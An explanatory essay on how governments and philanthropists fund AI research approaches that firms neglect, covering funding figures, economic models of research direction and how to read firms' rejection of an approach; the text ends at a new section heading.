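# Public and Philanthropic Funding for Neglected Approaches in AI Research

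## Who pays for AI research and what a diverse portfolio is

Firms pay for most research on artificial intelligence (AI), and they choose what to study with their own profits in mind. Governments and philanthropists also pay for some, and they deliberately spend part of their money on approaches that firms leave alone. An approach is a distinct way of trying to solve a research problem. One example is scaling neural networks, which means training ever larger versions of the layered statistical models behind today's chatbots. Another is formal verification, in which researchers prove mathematically that a system meets a stated specification and a computer checks each step. A neglected approach is one that gets little money or few researchers from firms, including the many approaches that don't deserve more.

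Economists have long asked whether outside funding can usefully fill such gaps. Much of their best evidence comes from medicine and energy, so how well it applies to AI is often a matter of judgement.

### Portfolios and diversity

A research portfolio is the set of projects that a funder, firm or field supports, and the share of resources each project gets. A search for lost keys illustrates why the mix of projects matters. Five friends have walked through a park, and one of them has dropped her keys. They agree that the keys are most likely in the car park (50%), then on the path (30%), then on the bank of the pond (20%). Suppose that one person searching the right place has a 60% chance of finding the keys, and that each extra person there has the same chance of finding them if the others miss them.

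Each friend, deciding alone, would search the car park. If all five search there, their chance of finding the keys is about 49%. If two search the car park, two the path and one the bank, it is 79%. Each friend's choice of the car park was reasonable, but the fifth person there adds less than one percentage point to the group's chance, while the first person on the path would have added 18.

A field whose researchers have bunched together like the first party is underdiversified, meaning it is less diverse than would be best for society, given what people know when they choose. Because the definition depends on what people know at that time, the later success of one method can't by itself show that a field had spread its money well. The five who crowded into the car park took the worse gamble, even if the keys do turn up there and they feel vindicated.

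The best spread also depends on the odds. If the car park has a 95% chance, the path 3% and the bank 2%, the best plan is to send four of the five friends to the car park, but this improves the chance of success by less than half a percentage point over sending all five there. So variety is valuable to the extent that people are unsure. Someone who thinks neural networks are almost certain to succeed can reasonably want a narrow portfolio, and some of the disagreement over neglected approaches in AI is about those odds.

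Research differs from a search for lost keys in ways that mostly favour variety. Several places may hold something worth finding, and nobody has a full list of them or agreed odds for each. A searcher who finds nothing still saves others from looking in the same place. This is a small example of a spillover, a benefit of research that goes to people other than those who paid for it. Computing needs can favour concentration instead, because some AI experiments need so much computing power that a funder who splits a modest budget ten ways can't run any of them properly.

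Diversity itself has more than one ingredient. It depends on how many approaches a portfolio holds, how evenly the funder spreads resources over them, and how different they are from one another. Five people in five corners of the car park are not a diverse search, and five laboratories training slightly different chatbots may not be one either. (Researchers who measure diversity fold these ingredients into an index.)

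### Four kinds of funder

Inside a firm, executives and research managers choose the projects. They answer to a board of directors and, through it, to owners who mostly want a return. When a project fails, the firm bears the loss, and managers close the project and reassign its staff. Outsiders may never learn that anyone tried, so another firm can spend just as much repeating the same failure.

Some AI firms must consider more than their owners' interests. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, told prospective investors in its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that it must balance stockholders' financial interests against those of people its conduct affects and against a stated public purpose. A trust whose members have no financial stake generally has the power to elect most of Anthropic's board. Such an arrangement gives directors room to fund research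 that won't lead to a product, but they still have to raise the money from customers and investors.

National science agencies, such as the US National Science Foundation and National Institutes of Health, rely on peer review. Researchers propose projects, other researchers score the proposals, a panel often meets to discuss them, and agency staff use these reviews to decide which projects to fund. The US agencies answer to Congress. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding* (2025), Congress typically approves the money each year, and most of the research serves the mission of the agency that funds it. A disappointing project usually still runs to the end of its grant, and the researcher doesn't have to return the money, but will have less to show the next panel.

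ARPA-style agencies take their name and model from the Advanced Research Projects Agency, now DARPA, which the US defence department set up in 1958. In these agencies, a programme director designs a programme around a goal, selects the teams and steers them as results come in. The director answers to the head of the agency, who answers to the government of the day. Failure is normal, and the director can stop a project halfway and give its money to a rival team. A peer review panel cannot do this because it disbands after choosing which projects to fund. The director can therefore act quickly, but much depends on one person's judgement.

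Philanthropists have the most freedom in choosing what to fund. A donor, or staff whom the donor trusts, picks the projects, sometimes with outside advice and sometimes based on a conversation. They answer to the donor or to a foundation's trustees, within the limits of charity law, and no voter, customer or shareholder can overrule them. If a project fails, the foundation may decline to renew the grant or keep funding the project anyway. This freedom lets philanthropists back ideas that every panel would reject, but also keep backing bad ideas for as long as the money lasts.

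These types of funder overlap. Chinese government guidance funds, for instance, are state investment funds that seek profits and also pursue the government's priorities. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly collection of statistics on AI, includes an estimate that these funds put $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023. Although this money is public, much of it may well be invested on commercial grounds.

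### How much each side spends

Industry worldwide spent more than $340 billion on AI in 2021, according to *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, *Science*, 2023). US government agencies outside defence allocated $1.5 billion that year, and the European Commission planned to spend €1 billion. The paper contrasts this with pharmaceutical research, where roughly half the funding in recent decades came from firms and half from governments and nonprofits.

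Those figures are now out of date, and they measure different things. The $340 billion covers all sorts of investment in AI, while the government figures are much closer to research budgets. Ahmed and his colleagues also gave a figure that allows a fairer comparison. In 2019 Google's parent company, Alphabet, spent $1.5 billion on its subsidiary DeepMind, which matched what all the nondefence agencies of the US government allocated to AI in 2021.

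The newest totals have the same flaw on a larger scale. Stanford HAI reports $581.7 billion of corporate AI investment in 2025, up from $360.7 billion in 2021. The total includes takeovers, purchases of minority stakes, private funding rounds and share offerings. About $214 billion of the 2025 figure was mergers and acquisitions, which transfer money from buyers to previous owners and need not fund any research. Capital spending is larger still. In *Follow the CAPEX*, the analyst Charles Fitzgerald (2026) puts the combined 2026 plans of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft at $720–740 billion. That money buys buildings and equipment, which serve paying customers as well as researchers.

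Company accounts give a closer measure of research spending. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, spent $34 billion in 2025 against revenue of $13 billion, according to Stan's *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (2026), which cites the *Financial Times*. About $19 billion of that went to research and development, according to a Chinese financial site's summary of the same story, 金融界's *IPO前“烧钱”不停，曝OpenAI去年支出高达340亿美元* (2026). Even this figure overstates research spending, because "development" includes work on the next product.

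The best recent figures for US federal funding are in the National Science and Technology Council's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026), the White House's annual account of federal computing research. Its tables add up to $3.9 billion of AI research and development in the 2024 fiscal year and an estimated $4.2 billion in 2025, including the defence agencies. Without the Department of War and DARPA, the 2025 figure is about $3.3 billion. For 2026 the president requested $2.8 billion, less than 2% of the $181.4 billion he sought for all federal research. The final budget may differ from the request, and the Council notes that actual spending on computing research tends to be higher.

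So OpenAI alone spent more than four times as much on research and development in 2025 as the whole US government spent on AI research. This ratio is far smaller than 340 to 1.5, but far more informative. It excludes the research budgets of Google, Anthropic, Meta and other companies.

The federal total also overstates the government's role in funding research on AI itself. The National Institutes of Health account for nearly $1.3 billion of the 2025 estimate, more than any other agency, and presumably much of that goes to applying existing AI methods to medicine. The National Science Foundation accounts for about $890 million and DARPA for about $324 million.

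Using award records, Stanford HAI finds $5.9 billion of US public spending on AI in 2024, including $5.1 billion in grants. The grants alone exceed the White House's figure for that year by more than a billion dollars, so the total depends heavily on which projects count as AI. For Europe, the same researchers could collect data only on contracts, which were worth $3.7 billion between 2013 and 2024. The European figure cannot usefully be compared with the American one because it omits grants, the usual way of paying for university research. None of these totals includes philanthropy.

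The imbalance in funding has also drawn researchers into industry. In Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson's North American data, the share of new AI PhDs going to industry rose from 21% in 2004 to almost 70% in 2020. Industry's share of the largest AI models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. Ahmed and colleagues argue that this shift matters more in AI than in other fields, because AI lacks the usual division of labour in which universities do basic research and firms apply it. Researchers at Google developed the transformer, the neural network design behind current language models, in 2017, and firms put it into products almost at once. Whoever dominates applied work therefore has a large influence on the direction of basic research too. Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry in AI* adds that a few firms in control of the most advanced models may compete less with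 each other in research.

Spending totals don't measure how diverse the research is, since a few rich firms could fund many different approaches while a thousand poorer ones all copied each other. But the totals do show that public and philanthropic funders don't have enough money to rebalance the field through spending alone. A $20 million grant is about a thousandth of what OpenAI spent on research and development in 2025, though it might support an approach with a few dozen researchers for several years. Any difference these funders make will therefore depend on which research they choose to fund.

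### What the evidence has to answer

The case for using public or philanthropic money in this way needs a yes to each of three questions.

According to economic models, competing firms might pursue the same approaches and neglect other good ones, even when every manager is sensible. Firms also ignore approaches that they have examined and judged unpromising, and outsiders can't easily tell which kind of neglect they are seeing.

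It is unclear whether public and philanthropic funders choose different projects from industry. The National Science and Technology Council describes federal AI research as work that "intentionally complements industry investments", but this is a statement of intent and doesn't explain how agencies pick projects. Peer reviewers belong to the same field as the firms' researchers, often trained with them, and may well share their taste. A programme director or donor could choose an unusual portfolio, or could fund fashionable work with fewer people to object.

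A grant may not change what gets researched overall. Economists call the research that would not have happened without a grant its additionality. Suppose the owner of some lost keys pays a friend to search the bank of a pond. If he was going to search there anyway, the payment has no additionality. If the payment does send him to the pond, but a second friend who was heading there sees him and goes back to search the car park, the search is no more diverse than before. Economists call it crowding out when public money reduces what firms spend in this way. The reverse, crowding in, would be if he found a footprint in the mud and two others came over to help. If this is common, even a small funder could shift a field in which firms spend far more.

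## Economic models of why firms neglect alternative approaches

Economists worried that firms do too little research long before they worried that firms do the wrong kind. Richard Nelson argued in 1959 that basic research is valuable mainly because it makes later inventions possible, often in fields nobody foresaw, so a firm that pays for it collects only part of the benefit. He thought the results should be free for anyone to use. The later essay *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Research"* finds that many of these points have held up, although some basic results turned out to be patentable.

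*Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (Arrow, 1962) gives three reasons why firms underinvest in research. First, research is risky, and firms can't fully insure against failure because the insurance would weaken their incentive to succeed. Second, inventors can't charge everyone who benefits from their discoveries, even with patents. If one inventor finds that a metal resists heat, another may think of testing chemically related metals. Third, knowledge costs almost nothing to reuse, so any price that rewards the inventor also deters some people who could have used it. Arrow expected the shortfall to be worst in basic research, which is useful only as an input to other research.

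He concluded that governments, or other bodies that don't have to make a profit, should pay for some research. His argument was mostly about the amount of research, which a government could increase with a tax credit while still letting firms choose the projects. He also noticed that at the start of an inquiry, people know least about which line of work is best. This suggested to him that a field needs "a wide variety of studies to begin with" and that researchers should drop the weaker ones as results come in. To drop the right ones, they need to see each other's results, which competing firms have good reasons to hide.

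Later economists took up the choice of projects directly. If firms choose badly, a general subsidy buys more of a bad mix.

### Acemoglu's two-period model

For most of the twentieth century, nearly all vehicle research went into petrol engines, although many people expected a large market for alternatives eventually. In *Diversity and Technological Progress*, Acemoglu (2011) asked whether profit-seeking inventors would neglect such an alternative even if they knew it might later be in demand. He did not treat the history of the car as proof that the market had chosen badly, since hindsight can't settle that.

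His simplest model has two periods and two technologies, one in use now and one alternative. A scientist spends a share x of his time on the technology in use and the remaining 1−x on the alternative. Spending time x on a technology gives him a probability h(x) of improving it, with diminishing returns. An improvement raises the technology's quality from 1 to 1+λ. In the second period, with probability p, the alternative takes over and the old technology becomes worthless. Other scientists may also improve on his work, with probability v, before anyone sells anything in that period, in which case they get all the revenue.

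An improvement to the technology in use earns money at once. It earns again in the second period if there is no switch and nobody has overtaken it. An improvement to the alternative earns only if the switch comes and nobody has overtaken it first. The scientist earns most when an extra hour is worth the same to him on either technology:

h′(x) · [1 + (1−p)(1−v)] = h′(1−x) · p(1−v)

Here h′ is the extra chance of success from a little more time. Economists compare such a choice with that of an imaginary planner who wants the greatest total value, whoever receives it. The planner also counts what other scientists build on the first one's work:

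h′(x) · [1 + (1−p)(1−v) + (1−p)v(1+λ)] = h′(1−x) · [p(1−v) + pv(1+λ)]

For example, let h(x) = √x, so that a quarter of the scientist's time gives a 50% chance of success, and let λ = 0.5. The ratio of the two time shares is then the square of the ratio of the two brackets. If p = 0.5 and v = 0.8, the scientist's brackets are 1.1 and 0.1, so he gives the alternative 0.01/(1.21 + 0.01), or 0.8%, of his time. The planner's brackets are 1.7 and 0.7, so the alternative's share is 14.5%.

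| Chance of a switch (p) | Chance that others improve on the work (v) | Scientist's time on the alternative | Planner's choice | Value lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 7.5% | 11.2% | 0.2% |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8% | 14.5% | 4.5% |
| 1 | 0.8 | 3.8% | 66.2% | 27% |

Faster follow-on work (a higher v) widens the gap between the scientist's choice and the planner's. It puts all of the scientist's second-period earnings at risk but doesn't affect today's, so he shifts toward the technology that pays today. The planner values an invention more when others improve on it, because they start from a higher base. The planner's bracketed term for the alternative simplifies to p(1+λv), which rises with v, while the scientist's is p(1−v), which falls.

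The last column shows the share of the planner's total that society loses when the scientist follows his own preferences. The loss is tiny in the first row, even though the scientist gives the alternative a third less than the planner would. It becomes serious only when the switch is very likely and others will probably build on the work. Someone can therefore accept the whole argument and still think the problem is too small to address.

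The result also depends on Acemoglu's assumption that v is the same for both technologies, so that others are just as likely to improve on work in the neglected one. If v stays at 0.8 for the technology in use but nobody follows up work on the alternative, and p is 0.5, the scientist gives the alternative 17.1% of his time and the planner gives it only 8.0%. The bias reverses because all the benefits that the scientist ignores now come from the popular technology. Assuming no follow-up work on the alternative may be more accurate when its field is almost empty.

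In Acemoglu's full model, which has many products and scientists, progress in the main technology spills over into the alternative and makes old patents on it worthless. Someone who develops the alternative can therefore be overtaken even if no one else is working on it. Every scientist in the model works on the technology in use. Acemoglu proves that moving a few of them to the alternative would raise long-run growth if products switch technology at least as often as scientists improve them, which is a demanding condition. Moving more scientists can raise growth even when switches are rarer, because it takes a lot of work to keep the alternative from falling far behind.

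A patent system that made later inventors pay earlier ones could in principle fix the problem. But then everyone who worked on lasers would owe royalties to Einstein, Heisenberg and Bohr, and Acemoglu doesn't think anyone could run such a system.

### Crowding into the best problems

Even inventors who collected the full social value of their work might choose the wrong problems. *On the Direction of Innovation* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2021) shows this with an example of two researchers and two problems, one worth 3 and the other worth 1. In each of two periods, a researcher working alone on a problem has a 3/8 chance of solving it, while two researchers on the same problem have a combined chance of only 1/2 because they partly duplicate each other's work.

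If both start on the valuable problem, each can expect to earn 1.25 over the two periods. If one starts on the lesser problem instead, his expected earnings fall to 0.90, so he won't do it. But his colleague's would rise to 1.65, and the total would rise from 2.50 to 2.55.

Hopenhayn and Squintani conclude that too many firms enter the most rewarding problems, and that they enter too early. They compare this to drivers who all choose the fastest road and so make it slow. Part of what a firm gains by joining a popular problem is a loss to the firms already working on it. A firm also has no reason to leave a good problem for later, since someone else would probably solve it first, while a planner knows that an unsolved problem keeps its value. When one firm solves a problem, the others working on it bear the cost of switching to another.

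Stronger patents don't help here, because they give inventors rights over solutions, but nobody owns the unsolved problem. An owner would hire only as many researchers as the problem needed. Tax credits don't help either, because they still let firms choose which problems to work on, and those choices cause the neglect. Prizes and academic careers may make the neglect worse by drawing people to a few famous breakthroughs, although governments have also used prizes and subsidies to attract firms to less rewarding work, such as developing drugs for rare diseases.

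In a rough calculation based on estimates of patent values, competition achieves only about 28% of the value that a planner would. The firms and the planner end up solving the same flow of problems in this version of the model, so the whole loss is the cost of researchers changing projects too often. In another version, in which researchers never change projects, the planner does at most about 20% better than the market. The loss from crowding therefore depends heavily on how often researchers change projects and what it costs them.

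The model covers different problems but doesn't distinguish rival ways of solving the same one. Applied to AI, it might explain why too many firms build chatbots and too few build, say, tools for designing materials. It is less useful for judging whether the chatbot firms all build them the same way.

### Racing to the easy invention

Firms may also choose projects because they can finish them first. Bryan and Lemus (2017), in *The direction of innovation*, find that firms race towards projects that are easy but less valuable. They find that firms are also drawn to difficult inventions from which they can keep a larger share of the social value. The market can therefore favour easy projects too much or difficult ones too much, so a funder can't assume that firms neglect difficult work.

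The same two economists and a colleague later described the race more simply in *R&D Competition and the Direction of Innovation* (Bryan, Lemus and Marshall, 2022). In their example, a vaccine is worth 10 if it comes first, and a drug is worth 6 if it comes first. Whichever comes second is worth half what it would have been worth had it come first, because there is less illness left to prevent or treat. Society gets 13 (10 + 3) if the vaccine comes first and 11 (6 + 5) if the drug does.

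Suppose the drug is twice as easy to find. A firm with many rivals will work on the drug, because twice the chance of getting 6 is worth more than a single chance of getting 10. It has little reason to care what happens afterwards, since it would be one of many firms competing for the second invention. A firm with no rivals would expect to make both inventions, so it would care about their order as much as the planner does.

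Making a field more lucrative can therefore further distort which projects firms choose. A general subsidy brings in more firms, and each then cares more about being first. Bryan and colleagues warn that a large non-profit working on the vaccine is one more rival, and may also push firms towards quick, short-term work. They recommend subsidies aimed only at the difficult and valuable project, joint research ventures between firms, and promises to pay for an invention at the value it had before any substitute appeared.

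They also tried to measure the distortion, using records of drug companies' projects from the first half of 2020. Vaccines made up 46% of new Covid-19 projects before 11 March, when the World Health Organization declared a pandemic, and 19% afterwards. They estimate that 74% more firms would have worked on vaccines under a planner. Of that gap, 10.2% would have remained even if firms had earned the full social value of their inventions. Racing seems to have done some harm, but most of the gap came from the problem Arrow described, in which inventors can't collect enough of the benefit.

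Bryan and Lemus argue that a policy can correct the direction of research only if it accounts for inventions that firms could have made but didn't. A prize committee can judge an existing drug but can't easily judge, or even know about, a vaccine that the same firm gave up. In an earlier abstract of their paper, reproduced by the economics blog Marginal Revolution (2017), Bryan and Lemus wrote that patents and prizes might leave society worse off than no policy at all. In the published abstract, they say only that these policies may fail to point firms in the right direction.

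Everyone knew a pandemic vaccine would be valuable before one existed, whereas much of the argument over neglected approaches in AI is about whether they would produce anything valuable.

### Redirecting research without diversifying it

In all these models, firms choose the wrong projects, but a more diverse portfolio isn't always the solution. Bryan and Lemus assume that researchers can switch projects freely and never duplicate each other's work. The social planner in their model therefore puts every researcher on the best project, then moves them all to the next one when it is done. Firms pursue projects in the wrong order, and spreading researchers more evenly across projects wouldn't fix that.

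Kortum (2012), in *Comment on "Diversity and Technological Progress"*, found something similar when he simplified Acemoglu's model. He assumed that improvements come more easily in the alternative, where more ideas are untried. Suppose that they come twice as easily, that the alternative takes over at a rate of 10% a year, that the interest rate is 5%, and that researchers working on a product in use would improve it every two years on average. By his formula, competing firms then put 5% of their research into the alternative, while the planner puts in 100%.

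The firms stop at 5% because they overtake one another, so each new entrant shortens the time for which an invention pays. Being overtaken does not make an invention less useful to society as a step towards the next one, so the planner has no reason to stop at 5%. Kortum agreed that firms neglect the alternative, but noted that the planner in his model chose a less diverse portfolio than the market did. Anyone who cites this literature in favour of variety needs to specify which model they mean.

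Kortum also doubted that competition explains why people stay out of alternative technologies. He suggested that the electric car was slow to arrive because batteries were poor, and that the field lacked the critical mass of talented people, learning from one another, needed to improve them. With enough researchers, the inventions would come, everyone would make enough money to carry on, and more researchers would want to join. He called the idea speculative and didn't model it.

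The disagreement matters to funders. If researchers in an alternative field mostly overtake one another, paying for a few more makes the field less attractive to firms, so part of the grant replaces private work. If they mostly help one another, a small grant may achieve almost nothing, while a large one could start a field that later grows without further funding.

### Researchers who don't follow the money

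Acemoglu thought that differences among researchers could partly correct the bias. Some scientists are unusually good at working on the alternative, some are more optimistic about it than their colleagues, and some just like it. If these differences are large enough, a few people will work on the alternative even though most would earn more elsewhere, and the economy will grow faster. But nothing ensures that the right number of people will have unusual tastes. In an extreme case, nearly half of all scientists might choose the alternative, which could be too many.

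A firm that wants the highest profit would tell researchers with unusual tastes to work on something else. Acemoglu saw this as a possible justification for universities and independent laboratories, where researchers can follow their own interests. These institutions probably do less to support alternative approaches in AI now that researchers have moved into industry, where managers choose the projects even though the researchers may have kept their unusual tastes.

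The remedy also requires researchers to disagree with one another. In a later paper, *Distorted Innovation*, Acemoglu (2023) suggested that many AI researchers most admire algorithms that match human performance, and that this draws them towards automation and away from tools that help people do their own work. Moving such researchers from a firm to a university would change who pays them but might do little to change what they work on.

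### How well the models fit AI firms

Economists designed these models with cars, drugs and patents in mind. Acemoglu's model requires a "quality ladder", in which each new product replaces the one below it. His result doesn't hold without the ladder, because then nobody overtakes the early inventor. Chatbots fit this assumption well, since a new chatbot can make the previous one obsolete within months.

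But the result also depends on what happens in the neglected approach. In formal verification, for example, if better chatbots make machine-checked proofs easy to write, they could overtake years of work by specialists, and firms would have little reason to pay for that work now. If progress in chatbots doesn't carry over and few other people are working on proofs, an early result might keep its commercial value for a long time, which would give a firm a better reason to invest than the scientist in Acemoglu's model has.

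The argument does not require patents, only that an inventor earns money until someone overtakes it and collects nothing from those who build on its work. The transformer fits the second condition, since Google's researchers published it and OpenAI built ChatGPT on the same design. A secret method or a large computing budget can meet the first by protecting a firm's earnings much as a patent would. But secrecy makes it harder for others to build on the work, which reduces the benefit the planner was counting.

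The assumption about the number of competitors fits AI less well. Acemoglu and, separately, Hopenhayn and Squintani assume so many small inventors that none expects to also make the improvement that follows its own. The most advanced AI models come from a handful of very rich companies. A company that expects to be among the leaders in ten years has more reason to do early work, because it can hope to build on that work itself. With fewer rivals, companies also have less reason to race towards whatever is quickest.

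However, Arrow showed that a monopolist has less to gain from an invention than a newcomer does. Suppose a company earns 10 from its present product and could earn 12 from a replacement. The company would gain 2 by inventing the replacement, while a newcomer would gain 12. Companies that make most of their money from chatbots might therefore be slow to fund alternatives that could replace chatbots, even if the companies don't compete intensely with each other.

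Acemoglu's model fits AI least well in its account of how a neglected approach takes over. In the model, the switch has an outside cause, such as a rise in oil prices or drivers beginning to care about pollution, and it happens whether or not anyone has worked on the alternative. An approach to AI usually takes over because it has started to work better than its rivals, and one that nobody funds may never reach that point. The probability p then depends on the research itself, so early funding could be worth more than the model implies if the approach is good, though a bad approach offers no switch to prepare for.

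### What a funder would have to know

A funder using Acemoglu's model would need to estimate how likely an approach is to take over, how quickly others would build on early results, and how much each extra researcher would contribute. The worked example shows how much the results depend on these estimates. When p is 0.5 and v is 0.2, society loses 0.2% of the value at stake because of firms' bias, and a funder could easily lose more than that through its own mistakes. If the switch is certain and v is 0.8, a funder could be wrong about many things and still do good.

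Nobody has such estimates for approaches to AI. Acemoglu himself thought in 2023 that markets were better placed than governments to experiment with new methods, and he preferred to correct measurable distortions, such as pollution or unusually high profit margins. He thought firms might still pursue too few approaches, but that it was hard to tell whether an untried approach would succeed or whether researchers' enthusiasm for a popular one was a fad.

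Some of the facts a funder needs are easier to find, such as how many people work on an approach and whether a success would earn its inventor money or mostly help others. Safety methods that every company could copy would mostly help others, which makes them good candidates for funding. A single firm has little to gain by paying for them, however likely a technological switch is. This argument comes from Nelson and Arrow, not from the newer models.

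Arrow's advice to begin with many studies and drop the weaker ones also requires less foresight from a funder, who can learn as the studies progress. This strategy works only if researchers share their results and the funder is willing to stop projects. It also fits poorly with Kortum's idea of a critical mass. A funder who pays for two researchers in each of ten fields may end up with ten fields that are too small to make progress, and could then mistake their failure for evidence that the approaches were bad.

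## When firms' neglect is evidence against an approach

Firms pass over many approaches because they are bad, though competition may also mislead them. AI companies employ many of the field's best researchers, they lose money when they choose badly, and some have already tried the approach they now neglect. A funder who looks for neglected approaches is therefore choosing from a pool that includes many that firms rejected for good reason.

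### How much a refusal counts

Suppose a funder is considering 100 approaches, of which 10 are promising. A firm backs a promising approach with probability 0.8 and an unpromising one with probability 0.1. On average, it backs 8 of the 10 promising approaches and 9 of the 90 others, and neglects the remaining 83. Only 2 of those 83 are promising, so learning that the firm has neglected an approach lowers the chance that it is promising from 10% to 2.4%.

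Good judgement only partly solves the funder's problem. A funder who judged exactly as well as the firm, and independently of it, would back about 1.6 of the promising approaches the firm passed over and 8.1 of the others. About one grant in six would go to a promising approach, compared with nearly one in two for the firm, which chose first.

The calculation uses Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a belief on new evidence. Each refusal multiplies the odds that the approach is promising by 0.2/0.9, the chance that a firm refuses a promising approach divided by the chance that it refuses an unpromising one. The odds start at 1 to 9, so after five independent refusals they are

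(1/9) × (0.2/0.9)⁵ ≈ 0.00006, or about 0.006%.

If four of the five firms copied the first, the funder has learned of only one judgement, and the chance that the approach is promising stays at 2.4%. A refusal also means little if the firm would probably have refused even a promising approach. For example, if firms can't profit from the approach and so would back it only 15% of the time even if it were promising, one refusal leaves the chance at 9.5%. A firm that examines only one approach in five, at random, will also pass over many good ones without judging them.

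| What the funder knows | Chance that the approach is promising | Value a success needs, as a multiple of the grant |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about firms | 10% | 10 |
| One firm passed | 2.4% | 42 |
| Five firms passed independently | 0.006% | 16,600 |
| Five firms passed, four of them copying the first | 2.4% | 42 |
| One firm passed, but firms couldn't profit | 9.5% | 10.5 |
| Five firms passed independently, but firms couldn't profit | 7.7% | 13 |
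| One firm passed, but it examines only one approach in five | 8.7% | 11.5 |

The last column shows how much a success must be worth for the grant to break even on average. The calculation assumes that every promising approach succeeds once funded and that the others produce nothing.

These probabilities are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. Firms probably decide partly independently and partly by copying each other, since they read the same papers and hire from the same universities. The table also leaves out the extra value of being first on an approach, as in the search for the lost keys, but that value would have to be enormous to outweigh five independent refusals. A funder needs to know why firms passed on a neglected approach before paying for it.

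### Why firms pass

Firms often neglect an approach because it doesn't work. The best evidence for this is serious attempts that failed, especially if several had enough computing power and failed for the same technical reason. If nobody has tried the approach properly, it may still not work, but firms' lack of interest is much weaker evidence of that. A funder may have to ask firms' former staff about attempts the firms never published.

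Some firms neglect an approach they expect to work because most of the benefit would go to others, leaving them no profit. These firms should be glad to use the results when someone else pays for the research. For example, companies might adopt a safety method soon after it is published, though none of them would fund the work. If firms ignore even free results, lack of profit is probably not the main reason they neglect the approach.

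A long time horizon is harder to confirm as the real reason firms neglect an approach, because people also say "it will take 20 years" to decline politely. A funder can check whether the same firms back other projects that would pay off equally late, and can compare progress so far with the schedule that supporters of the approach once gave. If supporters have been saying for thirty years that the approach is ten years away, it probably has some other problem.

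An approach may also run badly on existing chips. Researchers can test for this by comparing it with its rivals at an equal number of arithmetic operations, and then at equal cost. If it does well per operation but badly per dollar, the hardware is part of the problem, although some methods spend most of their time moving data in and out of memory, which a new chip might not fix. A funder could then pay for better software. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends that researchers write algorithms for new kinds of hardware before it is widely available, which would also give chipmakers a reason to build it.

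Imitation should be visible in when firms reject an approach and the reasons they give. Firms that copied a prominent rival will tend to drop the approach soon after the rival does and repeat its reasons, while those that ran their own tests have their own data and will usually have met somewhat different problems.

The reasons can also reinforce one another. Unsuitable chips make early results look poor, which discourages firms from pursuing the approach, so chipmakers see no market for more suitable chips.

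### The hardware lottery and the bitter lesson

In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) coined the title term for cases where a research idea succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, rather than because it is better than the alternatives. Her main example is neural networks, which most AI researchers neglected for decades, in large part because ordinary processors were bad at the matrix multiplication they need. Graphics chips, developed for video games, turned out to be good at it. In 2012 Google researchers used 16,000 processor cores to classify pictures of cats, and a year later another team did the same with two cores and four graphics chips.

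The chips that made neural networks practical may now hold back other ideas. Capsule networks, an image-recognition design from 2017, were meant to handle rotated objects better. They ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on chips specialised for matrix multiplication. Hooker estimates that developing a new chip costs $30–80 million and takes two to three years. A chip pays for itself only if it stays in use for more than three years, so designers mostly build for methods that are already popular.

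If she is right, poor early results are weak evidence against an approach. But she concedes it is hard to tell whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware. Capsule networks may have done poorly because the available chips didn't suit them or because the idea was mediocre, and slow training makes it expensive to find out which.

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) describes a history of AI in which the losing approaches mostly deserved to lose. Researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision kept building human knowledge of the task into their systems. This helped at first, but progress stalled, and general methods that made better use of increasingly cheap computation overtook them. The computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of most computer-chess researchers. In a speech-recognition competition in the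 1970s, statistical methods beat systems that drew on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract.

Hooker and Sutton both think that computing power largely decides which ideas succeed. Sutton treats it as a general resource that gets cheaper for everyone, while Hooker points out that it gets cheaper mainly for the operations chipmakers design for. Sutton's examples are also a reason to be wary of consensus, since most chess researchers were working on the method that lost. His lesson gives a funder little reason to avoid unpopular approaches, but it does give a reason to ask whether an approach improves with more computing power.

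Transformers, which can look back at every earlier word, have largely displaced recurrent networks, which read text one word at a time and carry forward a summary of fixed size. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compared small models of both kinds by counting arithmetic operations, which removes most of the effect of the chips. An LSTM, the standard older recurrent network, needed 7.9 times as much computation as a transformer to predict text moderately well, and 29 times as much to predict it better. Chips that favoured LSTMs would have had to make up a growing difference, so recurrent networks appear to have lost on merit rather than because of the chips.

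However, Gundlach and colleagues tested a plain LSTM and left out later versions. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) compared a modernised LSTM with transformers in 672 training runs, using models of up to 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). The modernised LSTM predicted text better for the same computation across the whole range tested. Three of the paper's five authors work at NXAI, the firm behind the modernised LSTM, and the transformer was a 2023 design, so the result needs a check by people with less at stake. But it suggests that recurrent networks as a whole may have been better than the version that lost, and nobody would have built the improved version if every researcher had taken that loss as final.

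Small experiments may not settle such questions. Gundlach and colleagues trace 88% of the efficiency gains they could reconstruct (measured logarithmically) to two changes, the move to transformers and a better balance between model size and training data. The benefits of both depend on scale, so a funder who can afford only small tests might see little difference between an excellent approach and a mediocre one.

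Hooker's later essay *On the Slow Death of Scaling* questions how much model size matters. Llama-3 8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, outperforms the older Falcon 180B, and Hooker credits much recent progress to techniques that need little extra training computation. But the small models she cites are transformers too, so they are good evidence that firms found clever ways to improve the leading approach, but give little reason to think firms overlooked a better one.

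Sutton doesn't think his lesson vindicates language models either. In *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 podcast interview, he told Patel that these models also absorb large amounts of human knowledge, and that he expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. He called the field "subject to bandwagons and fashions". Patel objected that firms already use trial and error to train language models on maths problems, with excellent results. Sutton answered that learning how the physical world works is a different matter. People can therefore cite the bitter lesson to support either scaling language models or replacing them, so a funder needs further evidence to choose between the two.

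### Firms that came back

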